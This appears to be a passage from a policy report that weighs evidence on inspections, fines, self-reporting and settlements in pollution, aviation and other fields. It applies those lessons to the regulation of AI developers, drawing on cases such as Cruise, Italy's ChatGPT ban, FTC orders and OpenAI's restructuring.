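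The extra random inspections did little because they went mostly to plants where there was less to find. The regulator already focused on the plants it expected to be the dirtiest, which might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections whose targets the regulator chooses cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate comes from simulations with an economic model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding on random inspections. The researchers also found that the regulator knew little about the plants' actual pollution and that better monitoring would reduce pollution further.

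There are so few AI developers that a regulator could inspect all of them, but it would still have to choose what to test. If officials tested Merrow's filter in three of the EU's 24 official languages, chosen at random, they would include Finnish or Hungarian only about one time in four. An official who had read the tutoring firm's complaint would start with Finnish. Discretion therefore works better when regulators receive complaints, incident reports and tips from insiders. But discretion also lets a captured regulator avoid inspecting the companies it favors. Random inspections would prevent this, so a regulator could reasonably keep a few.

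California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which let researchers measure their effects. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces inspected at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower compensation costs, so the average injury cost about a fifth less. The researchers detected no harm to sales, credit ratings, employment or wages.

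One likely reason random inspections helped in California but achieved so little in Gujarat is that workplace injuries cost employers money, while water pollution mostly harms other people. The two studies measured different things under different regulators, so any explanation is partly a guess. Levine estimated that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, which gives a manager a reason to fix a hazard once somebody points it out. An AI developer might similarly welcome an inspector who found that its chatbot was leaking customers' data, since it could lose those customers. A weak filter against questions about chemical weapons endangers strangers, so an inspector would need the threat of a penalty to get it fixed.

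### A fine that parents treated as a price

In 1998 ten private day-care centers in the Israeli city of Haifa had a problem with parents who arrived after closing time, so that a teacher had to stay late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded late arrivals for four weeks and then introduced a fine at six of the centers, chosen at random. Parents more than ten minutes late paid 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child. After twelve weeks the centers dropped the fine without explanation. The weekly averages per center, calculated from their data, were:

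| Weeks | Late arrivals, centers with the fine | Late arrivals, centers without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled and stayed high after the fine was dropped. Gneezy and Rustichini attribute this to what the parents learned. The contract gave the closing time but no penalty for missing it, so parents who were often late had to worry that the owner might do something drastic, such as expelling their child. They concluded from the fine that the owner was probably mild and that 10 shekels was the worst she would do, and they still believed this after the fine ended.

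A regulator's fine can also weaken deterrence if the developer concludes that nothing worse will follow. Suppose Merrow believes that repeated failures carry a 10 percent chance of withdrawal from the market, which would cost it €1 billion, so its expected loss is €100 million. If the regulator then imposes a €30 million fine and Merrow concludes that this is the only penalty, the expected cost of continuing to fail falls by €70 million. A fine therefore has to come with a believable warning about the next step in the enforcement pyramid.

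Some fines in American AI laws are small enough that developers could mistake them for a price. The 10-shekel fine for late pickup in "A Fine Is a Price", a study of Israeli day-care centers, was about 0.18 percent of the average monthly salary in Israel at the time. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is about 0.06 percent of a month's revenue for a developer that brings in $20 billion a year.

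The Haifa result may not apply widely. Gneezy and Rustichini didn't expect it to hold for very large fines. In a later online survey about the day-care situation, respondents said that a fine would make them less likely to be late, and they returned to their earlier answers once the fine ended. People may claim to be more punctual in a survey than they are in practice. But the Haifa result also failed to appear in a French city that began fining late parents. That city had involved parents in planning the fine, justified it by the burden on staff, and scaled it to income and the length of the delay. It also kept expulsion as a last resort, so parents had no reason to think that the fine was the worst that could happen.

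Who receives the money may also matter. In Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup's *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, a fine paid to the other party made public-spirited participants comply less, while a fine paid to a third party made them comply more. That seems to favor fines that go into a public budget, as the EU's do. But in the accident-prevention experiments in Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach's *Fines versus Damages* (2020), participants took less care when they faced a fine that went to good causes than when they faced damages of the same size. These experiments are too few and too artificial to show legislators where a developer's fine should go.

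In *Salience, Incentives, and Timely Compliance*, Dusek, Pardo and Traxler (2020) randomly varied the wording of 80,000 speeding tickets. Tickets that stressed the penalty for paying late raised payment rates, and the effect lasted. Stressing only the deadline had no effect. A survey experiment suggested that the wording changed what drivers believed about the penalties, much as the Haifa fine changed what parents believed about the owner, except that drivers learned the penalties were harsher than they had thought. The researchers also found that a 10 percent larger fine reduced on-time payment by about 2.3 percentage points. Drivers didn't receive these amounts at random, but the result fits the prediction that people resist more when the stakes are higher.

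### Trust in an authority and its power

Tax researchers have studied more directly how an authority's power affects trust in it. The psychologist Erich Kirchler and his colleagues developed the slippery slope framework, which has two dimensions. Power is the tax authority's ability to influence what taxpayers do, and trust is taxpayers' belief that the authority is competent and works in the community's interest. *The Relationship Between Austrian Tax Auditors and Self-Employed Taxpayers* explains that either can make people pay. Power produces antagonism, and people pay because enforcement is strict, while trust produces cooperation, and people pay voluntarily.

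Laboratory experiments in this tradition usually give participants an income, describe a tax authority as more or less powerful and more or less trustworthy, and record how much tax participants pay. *Tax authorities' interaction with taxpayers*, a theoretical paper, draws on earlier research to conclude that audits, fines and fair procedures all increase compliance. It also proposes that power and trust "mutually destroy or mutually foster each other". Which happens may depend on the kind of power. A later version of the framework separates coercive power, which relies on punishment and reward, from legitimate power, which people accept because they see the authority as lawful and professional. *The impact of powerful authorities and trustful taxpayers* (Gangl, Hofmann and colleagues, 2019) presents evidence for this version from Austria, Finland and Hungary. *Enhancing Tax Compliance through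 Coercive and Legitimate Power of Tax Authorities* summarizes earlier research, which suggests that authorities should use coercion and legitimacy together.

Both dynamics could occur in safety disputes. A competitor of Merrow's that finds a similar fault in its own filter will report it more willingly if it believes that the regulator would also have caught Merrow, since otherwise its candor only helps a rival that hides things. Here the regulator's power supports trust. But if officials respond to the report by searching the competitor's offices, the company may conclude that being open brings suspicion and next time send a short letter from its lawyers. The officials would then learn less and search more. Scholz's model predicts this damage when an agency monitors its most cooperative firms most closely, though he derived it from payoffs and the tax researchers derived it from psychology.

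The tax experiments are weak evidence about companies. Participants risk small sums and decide alone, whereas a developer's answer to a regulator passes through engineers, lawyers and executives who may trust the regulator to different degrees. Participants also know how much they owe, but a developer may sincerely disagree with the regulator about whether it has done anything wrong. In that case, greater trust would lead the developer to argue openly rather than comply.

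### From factories to AI developers

Researchers in Gujarat had hundreds of plants to divide into two groups, but a regulator might have only six leading AI developers. If it randomly assigned independent auditors to three of them, there would be 20 ways to choose the three. Even if auditing had no effect, the audited companies would all turn out more honest than the other three one time in 20. A takeover or a change of chief executive at one company could also spoil the comparison.

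A regulator could instead randomize within companies, for example by repeating a random fifth of the safety tests that developers publish. But a developer that saw the regulator repeat one of its tests would take more care with the rest, which would improve safety while making the effect of the checks harder to measure. Similarly, tentative evidence from Gujarat suggests that auditors whose work had recently been checked at one ordinary plant became more accurate at the other ordinary plants too.

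Pollution auditors and the engineers who checked them measured the same pollutants at the same outlet, against the same legal limit. Safety tests of AI models have no such shared measure, so Merrow's published failure rate and the much higher one from January could both be accurate for the same filter. If a regulator paid auditors for agreeing with a second tester, they would learn to ask the same questions as that tester, and nobody would try other prompts, such as ones in Finnish.

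In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, and Duflo and colleagues note that plants could have run their pollution controls only on those days. An AI developer can mislead an auditor more easily, by providing a different version of the model or changing the model before a repeat test. Regulators can partly prevent this with unannounced tests of the version that customers use. That wouldn't help with models a company uses only internally, because the regulator depends on the developer for access.

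These experiments also left out bargaining. Nobody in Haifa negotiated over the fine, and in Gujarat the researchers measured pollution and the accuracy of reports, not how disputes ended. The closest thing to a settlement in Gujarat was the bank guarantee. In the year before the study, about 3 percent of plants had to pledge one against their future conduct. It would be useful to know whether honest audits led to more of these guarantees or to more closures.

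A cheap laboratory experiment could test whether a jointly chosen auditor helps disputes settle. Pairs of participants could play a developer and a regulator in a dispute over a fine. Some pairs would see a report from an auditor both had accepted, and others a report from an auditor only one of them had chosen. The economic theory predicts more settlements in the first group. Students playing for small sums would be poor substitutes for Merrow's board and the European Commission, but if they ignored who had chosen the auditor, there would be less reason to expect a jointly chosen auditor to help settle real disputes.

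## Enforcement records from other industries

Regulators of pollution, competition and air travel have dealt with the same companies for decades. Their records show what companies did after confessing to a violation, promising to reform or breaking a deal. Unlike the participants in most experiments, these companies had lawyers and shareholders and stood to lose large sums. But their good or bad relations with regulators were not randomly assigned, so a pattern in the records can have several causes.

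### Why a raw comparison misleads

Suppose a regulator has closed 200 disputes, half with companies that have a history of cooperating and half with companies that don't. It settles 90 percent of disputes over minor faults and 40 percent of disputes over serious ones, and it ignores each company's history. The cooperative companies are also safer, so more of their faults are minor:

| Companies | Minor faults | Settled | Serious faults | Settled | Share of all disputes settled |
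|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 80 | 72 | 20 | 8 | 80% |
| Uncooperative | 30 | 27 | 70 | 28 | 55% |

In this example, good relations have no effect on the chance of settling, because each type of fault settles at the same rate in both groups. A researcher who looked only at the last column might conclude that good relations raise that chance by 25 percentage points.

Comparing faults of equal seriousness solves the problem only if the researcher can trust the seriousness ratings, which the regulator usually assigns. Suppose officials like the cooperative companies and record ten of those companies' 20 serious faults as minor. The files would then list 90 minor faults, of which 81 settled, and 10 serious ones, of which 4 settled. The settlement rates would still be 90 and 40 percent, so the researcher would find no favoritism, even though officials had treated ten serious faults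 as minor.

When officials resolve disputes informally, the records can miss settlements that good relations produced. If officials deal with 60 of the cooperative companies' minor faults by phone and never open a file, the records contain only 40 disputes with those companies, of which 26 settled. The gap in settlement rates between the groups shrinks from 25 points to 10, even though the cooperative companies fought no more often.

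### Companies that report their own violations

Under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has since 1995 reduced or waived the penalty if a company finds a violation through its own checks, reports it in writing within 21 days, corrects it (usually within 60 days) and takes steps to prevent a repeat. The agency also says it generally won't refer such cases for criminal prosecution. The policy doesn't cover violations that the agency or an outsider would probably have found anyway, that resemble the company's other recent violations, or that caused serious harm or may have put public health in imminent danger.

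Under a 21-day rule, Merrow would have had to report its January test results by late February, before the tutoring firm noticed anything in March. But a regulator might have decided that a weak filter against questions about chemical weapons endangered public health, and then Merrow would have gained nothing by reporting it. A rule like this therefore gives companies the least reason to report the most dangerous faults.

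Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied whether the nearly 3,500 facilities that disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003 then polluted less, and whether inspectors visited them less often. They matched 688 of these facilities with about 19,300 others in the same industries that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. They compared how the two groups changed over up to five years. They measured pollution by the number of one-time releases, which are toxic emissions from events outside normal operations, such as a ruptured tank. A company that regularly checks its own equipment should have fewer of these releases.

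After disclosing, facilities had 20 percent fewer one-time releases than expected based on the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year, when the average had been 1.7. They also received 17 percent fewer inspections under the Clean Air Act, although the EPA had never promised fewer inspections.

The declines in releases and inspections came from facilities with clean records. Among those with no violations or enforcement actions in the year of disclosure or the two years before it, releases and inspections each fell by 23 percent. Among those with a recent citation, releases fell by 7 percent, which could easily be chance, and inspections didn't fall measurably. The evidence that the two groups differ is stronger for inspections than for releases.

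Not all officials welcomed companies' disclosures of their own violations. A former EPA lawyer told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat them as a "red flag". One inspector said she would be less suspicious of a company that reported itself. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility with one mistake probably had others. Some EPA staff were tempted to watch cooperative companies more closely, which is a mistake according to Scholz's model, but on average inspectors watched them less closely.

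The study's main weakness is that facilities chose whether to disclose. A factory might hire a careful environmental manager who reports an old violation and also replaces the leaking tanks. Releases would fall after the disclosure, but the new manager would have caused both. Matching factories on their past records doesn't account for this. An inspector deciding where to go next can still use a disclosure as a sign that a factory is improving, but the weakness is serious for a legislator who hopes that rewarding disclosure will make more factories improve.

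Toffel and Short treat disclosure mainly as a signal. A company with a lot to hide takes a risk by attracting inspectors, so an admission is hard to fake. Joining most voluntary programs requires almost nothing, and Toffel and Short cite a review which found that members of voluntary environmental programs performed no better than non-members. By the same reasoning, a regulator learns little from a developer's signature on a voluntary code. It would have learned much more if Merrow had handed over its January results that month.

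Disclosures are a weaker signal of candor if companies disclose only trivial violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations disclosed under the EPA's Audit Policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and they more often involved reporting failures and less often emissions. Part of that difference comes from the policy itself, which excludes violations that caused serious harm. A company may also find missing paperwork more easily than a leak. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat disclosures as a measure of candor.

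Researchers disagree about whether inspections prompt companies to disclose their violations. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy with 551 that broke environmental laws but didn't use it, and found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. However, the agency had discovered the violations of every company in the second group, so those companies had also been under its scrutiny. *Should You Turn Yourself In* (Stafford 2006) used hazardous waste records and found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose, which fits the economic prediction that better detection leads to more disclosure.

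### Promises under supervision and under threat

Short and Toffel also found that facilities that promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if inspectors were closely watching them and their competitors, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of penalties. Facilities with poor records were less likely to follow through.

In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, Short says that regulators in many fields now impose compliance audits as part of settlements, but that her research shows these audits don't help. James Salzman, a former environmental manager at the manufacturer S.C. Johnson, explains in the same article that self-audits need the support of senior managers, who are less likely to give it "at gunpoint". He adds that big penalties do improve compliance.

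Regulators threaten the companies they already distrust, and some of those would have broken their promises anyway, so the finding is weaker evidence against threats than it seems. The result on inspections is less open to this objection, because inspectors also tend to visit the worst facilities most often, which should make close supervision look less effective than it is.

For AI, this suggests that an outside assessor required by an FTC order won't achieve much unless the agency also keeps checking. Developers volunteered for audits under the White House accord, but no regulator has to check that the audits happen.

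The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, has encouraged businesses since 1991 to set up internal compliance programs and has sometimes forced them to. Parker and Nielsen surveyed 999 of Australia's largest businesses about these programs. A separate article, *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009), points out that researchers had rarely tested the theory of responsive regulation as a whole. It distinguishes the "tit for tat" version from a "restorative justice" version, which relies more on dialogue and repairing the harm.

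Companies that saw the Australian regulator as a threat managed compliance somewhat differently as a result. Parker and Nielsen found better compliance management and better attitudes to complying among companies that saw it as both strong and fair, but only a minority of businesses saw it as responsive. A company that has never had a dispute with an agency has little chance to notice whether the agency follows the enforcement pyramid. The handful of developers that deal directly with the EU's AI Office will know much more about how it behaves.

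The survey's main weakness is that companies described both the regulator and themselves. Managers may think the regulator is fair because they already take the law seriously, rather than the other way around. A compliance program also doesn't guarantee compliance, since a company can hold training sessions every year and still fix prices.

### Learning or capture

Inspectors visited facilities with clean records less often after those facilities reported a violation of their own. This could mean that officials learned from the disclosures which companies they could trust, and used the time they saved to visit others. It could also be a sign of regulatory capture, with companies getting fewer inspections by admitting to missing paperwork.

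Releases fell at the facilities that inspectors began to leave alone but not measurably at the ones they kept visiting, which supports the learning interpretation. In the published version of their paper, Toffel and Short (2011) also report better regulatory compliance among companies that disclosed and conclude that these companies deserved the lighter enforcement.

But Stafford's results on hazardous waste fit the capture reading better. She also found that disclosing facilities were less likely to be inspected later, but facilities with good records may have gained less than those with poor ones. She suggests that some may disclose strategically to reduce future enforcement. The two studies cover different laws and pollutants, so each could be right about its own field.

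Lighter supervision also makes its own effects harder to measure. If inspectors make 23 percent fewer visits, they will record about 23 percent fewer violations even if the company's behavior hasn't changed. One-time releases are a better measure because they don't depend on an inspector's visit. However, facilities report them to the EPA themselves, and a manager who expects fewer inspections may count less carefully.

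A regulator could test the two readings by sending inspectors without warning to a random sample of the companies it has been leaving alone. The inspectors will find fewer violations there than elsewhere if officials have learned whom to trust, and as many or more if companies have fooled or befriended the officials. A regulator of AI developers could do the same by occasionally repeating the tests of the developer it trusts most.

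### Pilots who report their own mistakes

American aviation rewards honest reporting more than the EPA does. Since the 1970s, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before it shares the reports. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), generally doesn't fine a pilot or suspend a licence over an unintentional violation that the pilot reported within ten days. It can still record the violation, and the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

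The arrangement separates the body that learns about a mistake from the body that can punish it. A similar system for AI could have covered Merrow's January results, which probably fall outside the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. Merrow's testers could have sent the results to an evaluator such as the UK AI Security Institute, and other developers could then have tested their own filters in Finnish.

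It is hard to tell how much the reports have improved safety. Toffel and Short note that, according to US government auditors in 2004, the FAA and NASA had no formal national program for measuring whether the system worked. The number of reports is not a reliable measure, because it can rise while pilots make fewer mistakes. If pilots make 1,000 mistakes a year and report 10 percent of them, NASA receives 100 reports. If mistakes then fall to 600 and pilots report 30 percent, it receives 180.

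In 2015 the FAA extended the same thinking to its enforcement in general. Under its compliance program, officials respond to honest mistakes with training or better procedures, and keep formal enforcement for people and companies that are reckless, deliberately break the rules or refuse to fix the problem. This closely resembles responsive regulation. A fall in the number of fines since then wouldn't show that the program worked, because imposing fewer fines was the policy.

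No American airline had a crash with mass casualties between February 2009 and January 2025, which is consistent with a system in which people report errors early. Aircraft, training and navigation equipment also improved in those years, so the safety record can't be credited to the reporting system alone.

Pilots also have unusual reasons to report their own mistakes. They are on board if something goes wrong. They are also likely to be found out, because a second pilot or a controller may have noticed the mistake and the flight recorder may have recorded it, while a pilot who reports it faces almost no penalty. An AI developer may be the only one that knows about a failed internal test, so the same immunity would attract fewer reports.

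### Boeing

The FAA's cooperation with Boeing ended differently. The agency lacks the staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. Boeing used this system for the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software, MCAS, could push the plane's nose down without the pilots' input. Two of these planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026).

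In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the government, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about those changes. On the same day it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, in which Boeing admitted responsibility and prosecutors put the case on hold while the company kept certain promises. Delegation alone didn't cause the alleged deception, because the employees were accused of lying to the FAA's own officials. But the FAA would have depended less on what Boeing told it if it had tested the software itself.

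In January 2024, days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. In May the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to "design, implement, and enforce" a program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing disputed this, but the appeals court later treated the breach as a fact.

A regulator should carry out its threat when a company breaches an agreement, but after Boeing's breach the Justice Department negotiated a guilty plea. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea in December 2024, as a lawyer for the victims' families recounts in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). According to The Texas Lawbook, one of his reasons was that Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of an independent monitor. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Boeing would pay or invest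 a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and that it could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor.

The judge dismissed the case in November 2025, though he objected to the deal, which FlightGlobal quotes him as saying "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". By his account, the government itself had argued that Boeing failed to reform on its own under the first agreement, yet the second again left much of the reform to Boeing. But he found that the Justice Department had not acted in bad faith and had given adequate reasons, and judges have little power to continue a prosecution that prosecutors want to drop.

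In the Boeing case, the US government probably faced the kind of problem Ayres and Braithwaite described, in which the strongest sanction would do too much damage to use. A felony conviction can endanger a company's government contracts, and the United States depends on Boeing for military aircraft. A regulator could face the same problem with an AI developer whose models run in hospitals, banks and ministries.

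The families resemble the third party in the tripartism proposal, but with much weaker rights. US law entitled them to confer with prosecutors, and in 2023 a court found that the Justice Department had violated this right before the 2021 agreement because it wrongly believed that they were not legally victims of the crime. They gained little from that finding. By 2026 the Fifth Circuit considered their challenge to the 2021 agreement moot, because Boeing's breach had already ended the agreement, and held that it had no jurisdiction to review the reasons for the dismissal. In May it declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The families could speak at every stage after the first, but they couldn't block a deal or take Boeing to trial themselves.

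If Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement, the Justice Department can bring back the old charge, even if the time limit for prosecution would otherwise have run out. This deters Boeing only to the extent that it believes prosecutors would act, and they have already passed up one chance to prosecute.

The Boeing case also drew attention because it was a failure. The FAA delegates approval work to company employees on many aircraft, and the designs they approve correctly get little attention. The case shows how a cooperative system can fail when the regulator relies on the company's own account of its software, but not how often this happens.

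### Whether companies that settle offend again

According to the government, Boeing broke promises it had made in a settlement, but it is hard to say whether that is typical. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that 10 to 20 percent of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal resolutions involved companies that had already made a deal with the department.

That figure is the share of cases that involve repeat offenders, not the rate at which companies offend again. Suppose 300 companies have settled in the past and the department concludes 100 cases this year, 15 of them with different companies from that group. Repeat offenders account for 15 percent of this year's cases, but only 5 percent of the companies that had settled were caught again. Very large companies also have more employees who might break the law, so they would appear in cases repeatedly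 even if every settlement improved their conduct a little.

Regulators also watch companies more closely after a settlement, so enforcement records can make settlement appear to increase violations when it has no effect. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 companies that settled break the law, as do 20 of 100 similar companies that never came to the regulator's notice. If the regulator detects 80 percent of violations in the first group and 30 percent in the second, it will record 16 offenders among the companies that settled and 6 among the others.

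Repeat cases may also be more common because a consent order makes them easier to bring. Facebook accepted an FTC order on privacy in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated that order. The first settlement didn't prevent further charges, but it put the FTC in a much stronger legal position.

A better study would compare companies that settled with companies that had similar faults but fought and lost. Even then, the two groups might differ from the start, as the economic theory of settlement predicts. Researchers could get around this if an agency assigned cases to officials by rotation and some officials settled far more readily than others. Whether a company settled would then depend partly on which official handled its case, and any later difference in its conduct would be easier to attribute to the settlement.

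## AI disputes that reached an agreement, an order or a court ruling

Too few AI disputes have ended for anyone to compare developers that settled with similar ones that fought. The five disputes described here involved road safety officials, a privacy authority, the FTC, two state attorneys general and a defense department. They differ in how well the two sides got on beforehand, who discovered the problem, whether anyone outside examined it, what the government could threaten, and how long the result lasted.

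### Cruise and an incomplete account

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), settled one dispute with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) informally. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours, over the city's objections. About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

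On October 2 a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car. Cruise says its car could not avoid hitting her. The car then mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her. People working for Cruise took more than 100 photos and videos that night, including one of a trail of blood, according to *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (Insurance Journal, 2024). But Cruise first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting her.

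The next day Cruise showed a video of the accident to several public bodies, including the DMV and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its employees later admitted they had not explained the dragging. They said they had played the full video, though internet problems may have interrupted it in all but one of the meetings. The DMV said Cruise had shown it only part of the video and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

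Cruise recalled 950 cars to fix the software that had misread the collision. Its incomplete account of the collision was harder to put right, because it gave officials a reason to doubt what the company told them about the software.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had happened. Its lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024) describes their criticism of Cruise's leaders and of an us-versus-them mentality. This criticism makes the review more believable than if it had cleared Cruise, but *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) points out that GM was also the firm's client. The lawyers quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported nothing about GM's, so the review gave regulators little help in judging the parent company.

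The Public Utilities Commission still used the law firm's report in the proceedings it had begun against Cruise. Cruise asked for mediation and made a settlement offer on January 5, 2024. A week later, an administrative law judge ordered the company to file for approval of the offer and attach the report, so the commission could compare the offer with the evidence. In June, the commission approved a settlement of $112,500. The economic theory predicts roughly this outcome when both sides see the same evidence, but Cruise made its first offer before the report was public.

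Federal authorities took longer, and in September 2024 Cruise accepted a consent order from NHTSA and a $1.5 million fine. The company also had to plan how to comply better with the agency's crash-reporting rules, according to CarPro's *GM's Cruise fined $2 million for falsifying crash records*. In November Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record, intending to impede or influence the investigation. Prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal charge for three years. In return, Cruise paid $500,000 and promised to cooperate with any further inquiries, report to prosecutors every year and create a safety compliance program, according to RetailWire's *GM's Self-Driving Car Company Cruise Admits To Submitting False Report* (2024).

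The three payments came to about $2.1 million, while GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. The suspension cost Cruise far more than the payments because it stopped the business. Cruise's chief executive resigned within a month of the suspension, and the company later cut about a quarter of its staff. Cruise had still not resumed driverless service in San Francisco when GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing the cost and the competition. The federal terms were therefore barely tested.

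The sanctions also came in the reverse order of the enforcement pyramid, with the suspension first and the modest fines a year later. The DMV had tried a mild step in August, when it asked the company to reduce its fleet, but after October it no longer trusted the company enough to try another.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it had no office in the European Union, so any member state's privacy authority could act against it. The company also had no record with Italy's privacy authority, the Garante. On March 20, 2023, a data breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante issued an emergency order against OpenAI's use of Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country.

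In April the Garante set conditions for ChatGPT's return to Italy. OpenAI had to explain more clearly how it used personal data, let people object to training on their data, and check users' ages. It made enough of these changes for ChatGPT to return on April 28. OpenAI had reason to move quickly because the changes were a small burden compared with losing access to Italy, and the Garante did because other European authorities were watching to see whether it could get results. The Garante lifted the ban but continued its investigation.

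On November 2, 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million. It also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, as Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) explains. The Garante had concluded that OpenAI lacked an adequate legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data and had told people too little about it. It also alleged that the company had failed to report a 2023 data breach properly. The Garante said it had considered OpenAI's cooperative attitude when setting the fine, but it did not say what the fine would otherwise have been, so other developers could not tell how much cooperation had reduced it. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and went to court.

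The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's decision to fine OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The judge decided the case entirely on jurisdiction, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. Under EU privacy law, the authority of the country where a company has its main European establishment normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had set up in Ireland after the breach but before the Garante reached its decision. The law does not allow an ordinary appeal in such cases, so only Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, could revive the fine.

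The Garante imposed the ban within days and it produced changes within a month, whereas the fine took 19 months to prepare and produced nothing. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* treats the ruling as evidence of a structural weakness in European privacy enforcement. The ruling also affects bargaining, because a developer that expects to win on jurisdiction will offer little to settle, even if the evidence against it is strong and comes from an audit that both sides trust.

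No outside expert seems to have been involved in this dispute. The Garante could verify most of what it asked for in April 2023 by looking at the website, which helps explain how the two sides agreed so quickly without knowing or trusting each other. It could not have checked a promise about a model's behavior this way.

### Two cases at the Federal Trade Commission

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could generate product reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that these reviews contained specific details the user had never supplied, and that some subscribers had generated thousands of them. Without admitting fault, Rytr agreed to a consent order that barred it from offering a service for writing reviews. It paid no fine. The order became final in December 2024 and lasted about a year.

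Two of the five commissioners had voted against the case, arguing that the agency was punishing a company for what its customers might do with a general tool. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman when President Trump took office in January 2025. That December the FTC set the order aside, although Rytr had not asked it to. The agency said that the complaint had not shown a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. It was reviewing such orders under a White House plan.

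Neither side had broken the agreement, and no new evidence about Rytr had emerged. A consent order makes repeat offenses easier to punish only while the agency keeps it in place. A developer that expects the next administration to cancel its order loses less by signing, so it may settle more readily, but the settlement will benefit the public less.

The same leadership still brought AI cases. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, alleging that the company had misled its own small-business customers about refunds and about how much its AI sales software would earn them. The two sides settled in 2026. Republican and Democratic commissioners had disagreed only about cases like Rytr's, in which a company sold a tool that its customers could use to mislead others.

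Both cases were about deception, and neither company's product was as dangerous as a faulty chemical weapons filter, but they offer some guidance on safety disputes. If Merrow published a false failure rate, the FTC could treat it much like Air AI's sales claims, whichever political party was in power. If Merrow's safety report were accurate and a customer misused its model, the case would be closer to Rytr's, and its chances would depend more on who ran the agency.

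### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit, which later controlled a fast-growing company. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would give up control. State attorneys general oversee charities and can go to court to protect their assets, so Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it was based, had a say in the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both states' attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. In September the two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, wrote to the company about the safety of young users, after reports linking chatbots to deaths.

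Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings and California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced agreements with OpenAI on October 28, 2025. Jennings issued a statement that she did not object to OpenAI's restructuring, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can remove them. The nonprofit's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The company must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

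OpenAI was in a hurry because investors including the Japanese company SoftBank had made part of their funding conditional on a restructuring by the end of the year. A lawsuit could have taken much longer, so the attorneys general could put that funding at risk simply by objecting. They used this power before any particular accident had forced them to act, while OpenAI still wanted them not to object. They lost their best bargaining position once the restructuring was complete.

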